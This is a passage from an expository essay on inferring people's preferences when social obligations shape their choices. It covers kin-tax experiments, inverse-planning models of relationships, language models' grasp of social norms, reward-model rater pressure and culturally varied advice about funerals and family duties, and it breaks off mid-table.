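A modeller who left out the kin tax would also overestimate how much these workers value time off. Workers without an account came in about two thirds of the time and earned an average of 2,569 francs on the days they worked. If one of them is undecided about going to work tomorrow, the modeller would conclude that a day off is worth 2,569 francs to her. But if relatives will claim 9% of her pay, it is worth only 2,338 francs, and if they will claim 40%, only 1,541. He may therefore describe her as unwilling to work when she is responding to how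 much of her pay she will keep.

### What sharing is worth

Those calculations treat the money a worker passes on as worthless to her. But sharing is also insurance, which she may value even while she tries to avoid paying for it.

Suppose two cousins live off what they earn each month, and chance decides which of them earns 300 and which earns 100. By custom, the luckier cousin gives the other 50, leaving them with 250 and 150. Suppose also that each values money by its logarithm, so extra money matters more to someone who is poor. Before they know who will be lucky, sharing is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed income of 194, compared with 173 if they do not share.

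But once one of them has earned 300, she would pay up to 50 to hide it if her cousin would never find out and would still help her later. Both cousins would vote to keep the custom even though each would pay to evade it. This is the reverse of the social media trap, in which people would have to be paid to leave a platform on their own but would pay to have everyone leave.

Experiments on hiding money measure only the second wish. Boltz and colleagues say they estimate only the gross cost of sharing, because they could not measure what people get back as insurance. A modeller could therefore estimate a kin tax correctly and still be wrong to conclude that people would be better off without the custom.

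The overall effect of pressure to share is hard to judge. In Kenyan villages where more women invested exactly 80 shillings to hide money, fewer people had skilled or formal jobs and fewer farmers used fertiliser. The pressure may discourage people from investing, or people in poor villages may enforce sharing more strictly because they need it more. With only 26 villages and no random variation in the pressure, Jakiela and Ozier could not tell which.

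In Côte d'Ivoire, workers offered private accounts did not give less to other households. In the second experiment, they gave about 5,400 francs more over three months than workers offered visible accounts. Carranza and colleagues think this may be because some of the extra earnings still arrived as cash, or because workers shared their savings once they could withdraw them. The accounts therefore seem to have helped the workers without hurting the people who relied on them.

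That result depends on the rule that workers could lock away only earnings above their usual level. If everyone could also hide their ordinary wages, relatives might receive less help. Carranza and colleagues warn that widespread use of such accounts could have this effect. They suggest that public health or unemployment insurance might instead relieve the pressure by giving relatives less reason to ask for help.

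## Adding relationships to the inference model: experiments with human observers

Jakiela and Ozier could estimate the pressure from relatives because they included it in their model of how people invest. Most models for inferring preferences have no term for such pressure. Ordinary people routinely consider relationships when they judge what others want, and psychologists have recently added such a term to a model of those judgments.

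### Inverse planning

Psychologists use the term "inverse planning" for their version of preference inference. They suppose that an observer has a rough theory that people weigh an action's benefits against its drawbacks, and works backwards from the action to its causes. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer will infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers its food, since otherwise she could have stopped sooner.

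Inverse planning uses much the same calculation as IRL, with Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model. But while an IRL method that aims to learn motives succeeds if it recovers what the person wants, an inverse-planning model succeeds if it draws the same conclusions as human observers, even when the observers are wrong.

Now suppose Alice brings Bob, and they take turns biting from one burrito. Using a standard model, we would infer that both wanted the burrito and that biting it was easier than finding a knife. Most people would also infer that they are a couple or close friends.

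### Discomfort as a cost

To capture that second conclusion, Chen and colleagues split the cost of an action $a$ into physical effort and social discomfort:

$$C(a) = \text{effort}(a) + \text{discomfort}(a)$$

$$\text{discomfort}(a) = \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Risk is how much the action exposes one person to the other (for example, through saliva, touch or sharing secrets), regardless of their relationship. $I$ is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate. The exponent $\gamma$, which is not a discount factor here, sets how quickly discomfort falls as people become closer. If $\gamma$ is below 1, most of the discomfort remains until they are very close.

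With a reward added, the value of an action to the pair is

$$U(a) = w_v\,d\,g(a) - w_e\,\text{effort}(a) - w_d\,\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

where $d$ is how much they want the outcome, from 0 to 1, and $g(a)$ is how fully the action delivers it. The three $w$'s are weights.

As an example, a pair of colleagues ($I=0.1$) and a pair of partners ($I=0.9$) can each bite from a shared burrito or walk away. Biting gets them the whole burrito, takes no effort and has a risk of 1, while walking away scores zero on everything. The weights are 9 for desire and 4 for discomfort, and the exponent is 0.7, all rounded from the values that fitted the first experiment. The observer starts with no idea how much either pair wants the burrito, so the average guess is 0.5.

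| | Colleagues | Partners | Either pair, in a model without discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort of biting | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Desire above which biting is better than leaving | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average desire inferred if they bite | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average desire inferred if they walk away | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Seeing the colleagues bite raises the observer's estimate of their desire from 0.5 to 0.68. The same bite barely changes the estimate for the partners, who would share even a burrito they hardly wanted. Walking away is stronger evidence about the partners than about the colleagues, because awkwardness cannot explain why the partners walked away. A modeller who left out discomfort would mistake the colleagues' awkwardness for a lack of appetite and, after they walked away, estimate their desire at 0.13, about half the full model's estimate.

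### Six experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 American adults. Participants read 16 short stories about two people. In one, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game and have only enough cash for one hot dog. They either leave without it, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or take turns biting it.

Some participants learned how formal or intimate the relationship was, and others learned how much the pair wanted the food. In two experiments, participants also learned whether the safer way of sharing would be easy, for instance because clean knives were beside the stand. Participants rated whatever the story left out, before and after learning what the pair did, and the researchers analysed the change in each rating.

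| Experiment | Participants | What the story revealed | What participants inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, food | 481 | Relationship and effort | Desire |
| 1b, food | 237 | Relationship | Desire and effort |
| 2a, food | 239 | Desire and effort | Relationship |
| 2b, food | 120 | Desire | Relationship and effort |
| 3a, other situations | 239 | Relationship | Desire and effort |
| 3b, other situations | 238 | Desire | Relationship and effort |

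The other situations included sharing a lip ointment, sleeping under the same blanket and comparing salaries.

People's judgements followed the pattern in the burrito example. Participants took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and refusing to share as stronger evidence of indifference when it was intimate. Those who saw a formal pair bite from the same food were also more likely to conclude that a knife had been hard to get. When participants had to infer the relationship, they took biting as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or had no knife nearby.

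Chen and colleagues compared the full model with one version without discomfort and another without desire and effort. Each model predicted people's judgements for a story it had not been fitted to. In the first two experiments, the full model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.991. The noise ceiling, which measures how well the averages from one half of the participants match those from the other half, was 0.997. The correlations were 0.987 for the second pair of experiments and 0.988 for the third, with similar ceilings.

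The version without discomfort gave almost the same estimate of desire whatever the relationship, and it could not infer the relationship. The version with only discomfort correctly treated biting as a sign of intimacy, but it did not account for hunger or a missing knife and could not infer desire.

Some of these comparisons were easy for the full model, since a model with no variable for relationships was bound to fail on questions about relationships. A harder test is to compare the probability each model assigns to each participant's answer. Chen and colleagues had planned to use this as their main measure before they switched to correlations. By that measure, the full model as originally planned was not clearly better than the version without discomfort in experiments 1b and 3a, where participants inferred desire and effort together. It became better after the researchers examined its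 errors and added a rule that gives more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. In experiment 2a, it was only slightly better than the version with discomfort alone.

These results cast some doubt on the exact form of the model, but people's ratings still show that they adjust for relationships. The averages leave out a lot of disagreement, since differences between stories and conditions explained only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from people rating the same version of a story differently.

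Utility weights fitted only to the food stories also predicted judgements about other situations well, with a correlation of 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to those judgements themselves. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a special disgust at other people's saliva.

These experiments don't test whether observers are right about what people want. Carissa and Josh are fictional, so there is no fact about how much they wanted the hot dog. If the participants had shared a mistaken belief about couples, a model that reproduced the mistake would have scored just as well. To learn people's preferences with such a model, researchers would have to compare its conclusions with evidence from the people who made the choices.

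### Where the alternatives come from

An action is informative only in comparison with what the person could have done instead. Everyday stories don't list these alternatives, whereas in most earlier tests of inverse planning, the experimenter either listed them or put a simulated agent on a grid where it could only move in a few directions.

Chen and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3.3, the story, what the pair did and the question for participants, and asked which other actions the two people were realistically choosing between. It usually listed two to four. The researchers repeated the listing 20 times for each version of each story because the answers varied. In separate queries, the language model rated each action from 0 to 6 for how fully it achieved the goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed the people to each other. The inverse-planning model used these ratings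 in the equation for $U$ to make its inferences.

The burrito example shows how much the inference depends on the list. Suppose the observer knows the pair are hungry ($d=0.9$), thinks they are equally likely to be colleagues or partners, and sees them bite from the same burrito. Cutting it in half has no social risk, but fetching the knife carries a penalty of 0.4 units if it is within reach and 3.2 if it is far away.

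| Options on the observer's list | Colleagues would bite | Partners would bite | Inferred chance that they are partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bite or leave | 99% | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Bite, leave or fetch a distant knife | 37% | 92% | 71% |
| Bite, leave or use a knife within reach | 4% | 40% | 92% |

An observer who doesn't think of the knife learns almost nothing about the relationship from the bite, since anyone that hungry would bite. But if the observer wrongly imagines a knife within reach, they will mistake two hungry colleagues for a couple. The shopper never noticed the cheaper peanuts, so a robot that assumed otherwise would make the same kind of mistake.

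The language model's list is also a guess about what an observer would consider, so it may not match the options the pair had. Chen and colleagues did not compare the lists or ratings with human ones. All versions of their model used the same lists, so comparing them was fair. But the high correlations depend partly on how much the language model has learned about American habits.

The researchers told it to respond as "a regular adult from the United States", and the stories and participants were also American. They note that in some cultures, people in fairly formal relationships commonly eat from a communal dish or discuss their salaries. They suggest that the discomfort term may apply widely while the list of risky actions varies across cultures, but they have not tested this.

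An American listing a family's options for a funeral in KwaZulu-Natal might include a small private service and leave out the relatives who would refuse to accept one. Local people would be a better source. The trainee interviewers who corrected Case and colleagues' invented answers evidently knew what each family ought to have spent, so they could probably also have listed a family's realistic options and rated the penalty for each.

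### From discomfort to duty

Modelling a funeral would also require a different kind of social cost. Discomfort is a cost of doing something and shrinks as people become closer, whereas a social obligation imposes a cost for not doing something, which is often larger for close relatives. In Chen and colleagues' model, walking away has no social cost, so it cannot represent someone who eats from a shared dish because refusing would hurt their partner.

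These two costs can be hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. In the following invented example, two pairs decide whether to eat from a shared dish, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| | They want the dish but find sharing awkward | They dislike the dish but refusing gives offence |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward difference (eat minus refuse) | +3 | −1 |
| Effect of the relationship on that difference | $-4(1-I)$ | $+4I$ |
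| Total in the most formal relationship | −1 | −1 |
| Total in the most intimate relationship | +3 | +3 |

Both pairs behave identically at every level of intimacy, because $3-4(1-I)$ equals $-1+4I$. An observer who watched people in many relationships would still not know whether they liked the dish. As with the funerals, choices made in private could show whether they do.

Chen and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assumption, since desire in their model cannot fall below zero and refusing never gives offence. If a modeller applied their formula unchanged to the invented household that would rather hold a modest funeral, he would again conclude that it wanted the lavish one. He would have to let the household dislike the lavish funeral and replace discomfort with a penalty for falling short:

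$$\text{social cost}(a) = s \times \text{shortfall}(a) \times K$$

Here the shortfall is how far the funeral falls below what others expect, $K$ is how strongly they hold this family to the standard, and $s$ is how much the family minds. As before, we could not estimate $s$ from visible funerals alone.

#### Doing something because it is the job

Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue in *The Institutional Stance* that people explain behaviour by roles and rules as well as by mental states. This literature comes closest to modelling duty in work on such roles. Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025) described a freelance worker called Teal, who chooses between two tasks every hour, in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*. Two of the four possible tasks are paid work. Participants watched four choices and rated how much Teal liked each task and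 how much Teal cared about the job.

In the model, the reward from a task is Teal's personal liking for it, between −1 and 1, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 if the task belongs to the job. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not determine how much of the reward comes from each. If Teal likes both paid tasks 0.3 more and the bonus is 0.3 smaller, every choice stays the same. The model can still produce an estimate because it starts with equal probability on every value within those ranges. This starting point is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

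In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.87, but a count of how often Teal chose each task correlated with them at 0.92. A second experiment, with 50 other people, used sets of choices for which the two methods disagreed. The count's correlation was 0.95, while the model's was 0.16, which was not clearly different from zero.

Participants did make some allowance for the job. Among tasks Teal had chosen equally often, they tended to think Teal liked the paid ones less. But they mostly judged how much Teal liked a task by how often Teal chose it. If people judge funerals the same way, they will overestimate how much families want whatever custom requires most often.

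#### Learning that a rule exists

Teal's observers knew which tasks belonged to the job, but a stranger in a village may not know what families must do. Tan and Ong (2019) proposed in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* that people separate norms from desires by assuming that everyone in a situation shares the same norms but has their own desires. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), artificial agents learn norms in a related way, by assuming that the others already comply with them.

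Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about a diner named Bailey, who leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it. Seeing this made participants think a norm of returning trays was less likely. Their estimate rose again if another diner, Casey, asked Bailey to take the tray back. A modeller could look for similar reactions to a cheap funeral, because they would be better evidence of an obligation than the usual size of funerals.

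But even reactions can be ambiguous. *What people learn from punishment* applies inverse planning to an authority's decision to punish. It suggests that such a model could help explain why the two sides often continue to disagree about a punishment, with the authority believing that it is acting justly and the target thinking the offence was minor.

People also infer rules simply from seeing many others do the same thing. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed participants groups of cartoon characters, some of which moved in straight lines. Participants thought the group probably had a norm of moving that way when three quarters or more did so, and probably had none when only a quarter did. These judgements did not depend on what participants inferred about the characters' desires.

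This shortcut could mislead an observer about dowry. The payments became common enough in rural India to look like a norm, but Chiplunkar and Weaver attribute them to competition for grooms. A custom can also be nearly universal because almost everyone enjoys it, as may be true of some festivals.

#### When somebody else is watching

In Chen and colleagues' model, discomfort depends only on the two people who act, but a family holding a funeral also has to think about the guests. The model in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, by Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, includes an audience. In their stories, Red chooses a fruit before Green does, sometimes while a third character, Purple, watches. Red's reward depends on which fruit Red prefers, how much Red cares about Green, and how close Purple's opinion of Red is to the opinion Red wants Purple to have.

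In one story, both Red and Green prefer apples. Red takes the only apple when Purple is away but leaves it for Green when Purple is there. The 100 participants generally inferred that Red wanted Purple to think that Red liked Green. In the model, concern for Purple's opinion has no effect on Red's choice when Purple is absent, so comparing the two scenes reveals this concern.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's judgements of what Red wanted Purple to think, but only 0.52 with their judgements of how much Red cared about Purple's opinion. The second correlation rose to 0.97 after Btesh and colleagues changed how the model answered that question and added a simple rule, which they had not planned in advance, that Red cares if Red's choice changes when Purple is watching. A rule like this can't be applied to a funeral if nobody ever sees the family arrange one in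 private.

#### Two people or one

Chen and colleagues treat each pair as a single agent with one desire and one level of discomfort. This is reasonable for friends who both want a hot dog, but it cannot represent someone who takes a bite reluctantly. They acknowledge that modelling reluctant or nonconsensual acts may require separate beliefs for each person.

A single measure of intimacy also leaves out rank. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) reports six experiments with 599 American adults, who expected equals to take turns being generous. When one person had more power or status, participants expected whoever was generous the first time to be generous again, whether that person ranked higher or lower. The wedding guest in Guizhou whose host will later repay the gift resembles the equals who take turns. A villager who gives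 to an official may instead expect to keep giving, and a modeller who assumes the villager expects a return gift would then misread the villager's reasons for giving.

A model of a dowry would need several agents instead of one. The bride's parents pay and the groom's family receives, so giving them one shared desire for the payment would hide the conflict between them. The bride and groom may want something different from either set of parents. The modeller would also need to know what other families are offering, since their bids set the price.

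## Language models and reward models as judges of social norms

Chen and colleagues asked a language model what two people with one hot dog might do and how far each option would expose them to each other. If language models can answer such questions reliably, they could supply the social knowledge that the funeral modeller lacked. He would need to know what the village expects, which he might have to infer from behaviour if nobody has written it down, and whether a family that meets the expectation wants to. Researchers have tested how well models know norms and learn new ones, but they have hardly tested whether models can tell if people who follow a norm want to.

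### Predicting what people find appropriate

Language models predict everyday American norms well. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride. A group of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these combinations were from 0 to 9, and the researchers asked language models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5 missed the average by 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96% of them.

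This comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while each person gave their own. The study's margins of error imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. A typical person's rating would therefore differ from the average by about 1.6 points simply because opinions vary. But the modeller wants to know the shared standard, which the models predict well.

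Different language models also make some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude and Gemini rated it too low as well. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model would catch only some of the first one's mistakes. The 15 situations did not include a wedding or a funeral.

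### Predicting what happens to people who break a norm

To estimate a social penalty, the modeller also needs to know how others will react. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 everyday norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 Americans how the violator and various observers would feel, and what the observers would do and ought to do. They also put the same questions to six language models.

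| What people expected observers to do | Family and close friends | Coworkers and acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the violator | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

The models predicted more punishment than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, and their predictions differed most from people's on how strangers would react. When asked what observers ought to do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro overestimated the penalties even though they rated how wrong the acts were much as people did.

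This bias would distort the modeller's estimate of what a household wants. In the invented funeral example, the total difference was +2 and the social cost was 3, so the household's own difference was −1. Ignoring the social cost would make the obligation look like a desire. If a language model instead puts the cost at 5, the modeller will calculate −3. The same exaggeration would hide a real desire in a household that faces no pressure and likes lavish funerals (+2), making it seem not to care either way.

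The models also predicted too little shame and guilt among the violator's family and friends. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected from close observers, compared with 4% to 11% in the models' answers. Relatives who share the disgrace of a poor funeral have a reason to help pay for a better one, and a model that treats them only as critics will leave out that reason.

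The human answers are also predictions rather than records of what observers did, and some scenarios had as few as three raters. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If these participants did so too, the models' predictions are even further from how observers actually react.

### Learning a norm that nobody has written down

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about American manners, but a village's rules may not appear in any text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form. A newcomer controlled by a language model enters a simulated café, shop or post office where the other characters mostly follow one of these rules. Anyone who breaks it gets a red cross that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work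 out the rule, then must complete errands in new episodes without breaking it.

| | Completed the errands without breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7% |
| People, best attempt at each rule | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow the rules it knew, so most of its failures came from not learning a rule. The human result covers only 25 of the rules and counts the best of about four attempts at each, so it shows that people can solve the task but not how well a typical person does.

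The models learned most from their own penalties, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. It kept this belief after watching other characters make 173 such moves without a penalty, until it received a penalty itself. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the rules, its success on unfamiliar rules rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

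Newer models may do better, but this weakness would be serious for anyone studying funerals. Most evidence about a funeral norm comes from families who comply with it, since few will hold a cheap funeral to test it. Outside observers never face the penalty. Real penalties are also harder to see than a red cross, because neighbours may just stay away from the offending family's next ceremony.

In a more encouraging result, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, although its success fell on two of the eight. It can therefore distinguish a common habit from an enforced norm when penalties are visible, as an observer of festivals or dowries would need to do.

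### Fitting in without knowing what people want

An AI system can coordinate well with people without understanding their motives. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 short games in which 96 people played in pairs, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle at a crossing. Players started with 50 points, lost some for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

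Yang and colleagues compared good games with bad ones and identified three principles. Successful players made the outcome clear early, took complementary roles so that one went and the other yielded, and usually let whoever had the advantage go first. The researchers put these principles into a language model's instructions, then trained a faster model to copy its decisions in real time. When this model played with people, the pair's total score was nearly four times what it was with plain instructions, and 43% higher than that of two human players.

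Most of the gain over plain instructions probably came from avoiding collisions, since the model that used the principles did only 12% better than one told simply to put safety first. In games between AI players, it also scored higher than models trained to copy human play, even those trained on only the best human games.

In this game, the points determined each player's goal, so the model did not have to discover what the players wanted. A driver who yields might be polite, nervous or further from the crossing, and the model can coordinate with the driver in any of these cases. Similarly, an assistant could help plan a funeral that satisfies the whole village without finding out whether the family wanted that kind of funeral.

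Rai and colleagues come closest to distinguishing compliance from desire. They treat guilt and shame as signs that people have made a rule their own, and other people's anger as a sign that the community enforces it. But someone can feel guilty about breaking a rule they would like to see abolished.

A direct test would need data on people's private choices. Researchers could adapt Jakiela and Ozier's experiment in Kenya by showing a model only the investments that women made in public and asking it to predict what similar women would invest in private. They would need new data, because the model may have read the published results.

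### What a rater's choice can mean

Reward models, which learn to score answers from people's comparisons, raise the same problem, because raters also choose under social pressure. Suppose a user with little money asks for help with his father's funeral. Answer A explains how to raise money for a large funeral, and answer B suggests a small one. Three raters each choose A 73% of the time, but for different reasons.

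| Reward difference (A minus B) | Rater who likes A | Rater who thinks she ought to approve of A | Rater who follows the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she likes | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| What she thinks it proper to approve | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| What the instructions require | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| How often she chooses A | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| How often she would choose A on liking alone | 73% | 27% | 50% |

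A reward model fitted to these choices scores A one point higher than B and correctly predicts all three raters' choices. But we can't tell from the score why they chose A. An assistant trained with this reward model will encourage large funerals even for users who, like the middle rater, would privately prefer a small one.

Instructions can determine a rating regardless of the rater's own preferences. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on child safety, includes scoring rules for Chinese family conflicts that penalise answers advising a child to defy or directly confront parents. These rules may protect children from real consequences, but the scores a grader gives under them don't show what she thinks of filial duty.

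Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three sets of preference data whose raters had different roles. They used a language model to judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The gaps below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

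| Dataset | The raters' role | Gap for all claims | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website voted for an answer | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries compared answers for a project on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

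Website users often preferred answers that agreed with a user who was wrong about a moral question, while raters on the values project slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have judged differently because of their roles. But the datasets also contain different questions, answers and people, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the roles.

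Raters can also read the same instruction differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. They argue that some ratings express no real preference, and suggest finding these by checking whether people answer equivalent questions consistently. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

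However, consistency tests would not identify a rater who is complying with a norm, because someone who always approves of the dutiful answer will pass them all. Ghafouri and colleagues' category of genuine preferences covers both values and tastes, so it would still combine what people approve of with what they like.

None of these studies had the same people judge the same answers both in private and in front of an audience. That comparison would be the most direct way to measure how much of a rating is an attempt to appear proper, though it would not detect the effect of a sense of duty that persists when nobody is watching.

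### Preferences across cultures

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that the values they preferred varied widely within every country. But the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The answers mostly favoured secular values and individual self-expression, and a typical set of four had only a 15% chance of including one with traditional values.

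Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers on offer are secular, the ratings can't show that anyone wanted a religious one. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised the chance of a traditional one to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which may help explain why its raters seem less fond of agreement.

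*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked about acceptability instead. Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 questions, marking each answer acceptable or not independently of the others. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. Training a model towards a single best answer would discard the other acceptable ones. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

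The 79% figure is weaker evidence of different cultural standards than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended the discarded answers on coherent local or practical grounds. The study also didn't ask participants which answer they liked best. Asking that as well would show when people accept an answer they wouldn't choose for themselves.

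Training separate reward models for different communities can reduce the averaging between them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) improved a minority reward model's performance by up to 7 points in tests covering seven countries. But if everyone in a community approves of lavish funerals because the others do, a reward model for that community will only learn the obligation more accurately. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored content inconsistently across languages.

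### Advice about family duties and ceremonies

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas included an arranged marriage, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (advice that put the group first) to 5 (advice that put the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey data from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points in Nigeria, but in Japan the advice was more group-minded than the survey data.

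The size of these gaps is doubtful. For example, the study compares advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. It also gives India the lowest possible survey score on women's careers, which would require every respondent to give the same extreme answer.

Even with perfect survey data, advice that departs from local values could suit the person asking. The woman whose husband wants her to stop working says in her question that she doesn't want to give up her career. The survey average is some evidence of the pressure she faces, but poor evidence of what she wants. An assistant that adjusted its advice to the average might end up arguing for what her family wants.

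No published study appears to have tested advice about ceremonial spending directly. Jeripity Venkata's closest question is about someone who must choose between a professional opportunity and the community's annual religious event, and it doesn't mention money. The average gap on that question was almost zero, but the survey scores ranged from 1.09 in Nigeria to 5 in Japan, so large gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

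*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real ceremonies. It tested 18 models on simulated conversations with users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions, some of whom needed help with weddings or funeral rites. On average, the models avoided all the hidden taboos and safety problems in 81% of conversations. The main results combine ceremonies with topics such as food and housing, so they do not show how good the advice about ceremonies was.

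In one conversation, a young woman in Singapore who works night shifts wants to hold a short, quiet rite for her mother in a small flat. Under the scoring rules for her case, the assistant commits a violation if it recommends skipping funeral rites. That suits this user because she wants a rite. But if the same rule applied to someone holding the rite only to satisfy her relatives, an assistant would lose marks for helping her avoid it.

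Models can also misidentify the custom itself. When *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) described a wedding in an Indian community where the groom's family pays a bride price, models called the payment a dowry. A dowry comes from the bride's family, so an adviser who made this mistake would tell the wrong family to save for the payment.

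## Whether an obligation counts as a preference

An adviser who correctly identifies a custom still has to decide whether a family that follows it wants to follow it. Suppose a father dies in KwaZulu-Natal, and his eldest son borrows 1,400 rand to pay for the lavish funeral that the neighbours expect. The loan is about the average size for a funeral there, and the moneylender charges 30% a month. As in the earlier invented example, the family's own reward is 1 lower for a lavish funeral than for a modest one, but a modest one carries a social penalty of 3. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a family prefers the lavish funeral, and an AI assistant that advises the son has to act on some answer.

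### Counting whatever governs the choice

The simplest answer is that the family chose the lavish funeral, so that is what it prefers. The family cares about its neighbours' good opinion as well as food and school fees, so the obligation belongs in the reward function with everything else. The family's preference is then the total, +2, and an assistant should help it pay for the funeral.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, defend a strict form of this idea. For them, saying that someone prefers one option to another means only that the person chooses it when both are available. Utility functions help economists predict behaviour but have no authority of their own. They argue that choices should guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". On this view, nobody has to establish whether the son acted from love or fear, and no adviser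 can overrule him by claiming to know his mind better than he does.

Critics have long complained that revealed preference can explain any choice. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) pointed out that economists can define a person's interests so that any consistent chooser appears to pursue them. Egoists, altruists and class militants all appear to maximise their own utility in this "enchanted world of definitions". Whatever the son had done about the funeral, an economist could have recorded it as his preference.

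Economists can reply that the theory does require consistency, so someone who kept reversing his choices would refute it. Sen grants this, and adds that economists have derived a surprising amount about consumer demand from consistency alone. But he doubts that they can often test it in daily life. People like variety, so a single change of choice proves little, and over longer periods an inconsistency looks just like a change of taste. Consistency is even harder to test in funeral choices, because a family holds few funerals, years apart, and each is for a different person.

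A modeller can improve his predictions by letting the reward depend on who is watching. But he can't work out from revealed preference that he should include the audience rather than the weather, so he has to learn about the obligation first.

### Counting only what remains without the pressure

Economists who measure a kin tax treat relatives' claims as a cost, and estimate what people want from the choices they make when relatives cannot see. For the funeral, this approach gives a preference of −1, meaning that the family wants the modest funeral but buys the lavish one to avoid a penalty. A revealed-preference model that includes the audience makes the same predictions, and the two approaches differ in which number is called the family's preference.

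The distinction matters when somebody can change the social pressure. As with the gift-givers in Guizhou, the family's choices never show whether it would like its neighbours to expect less. The table compares this family with one that behaves identically but likes lavish funerals (a reward difference of +2 and no social cost). The figures show how much better or worse off each family would be than it is now.

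| | Family that likes lavish funerals | Family that fears the neighbours |
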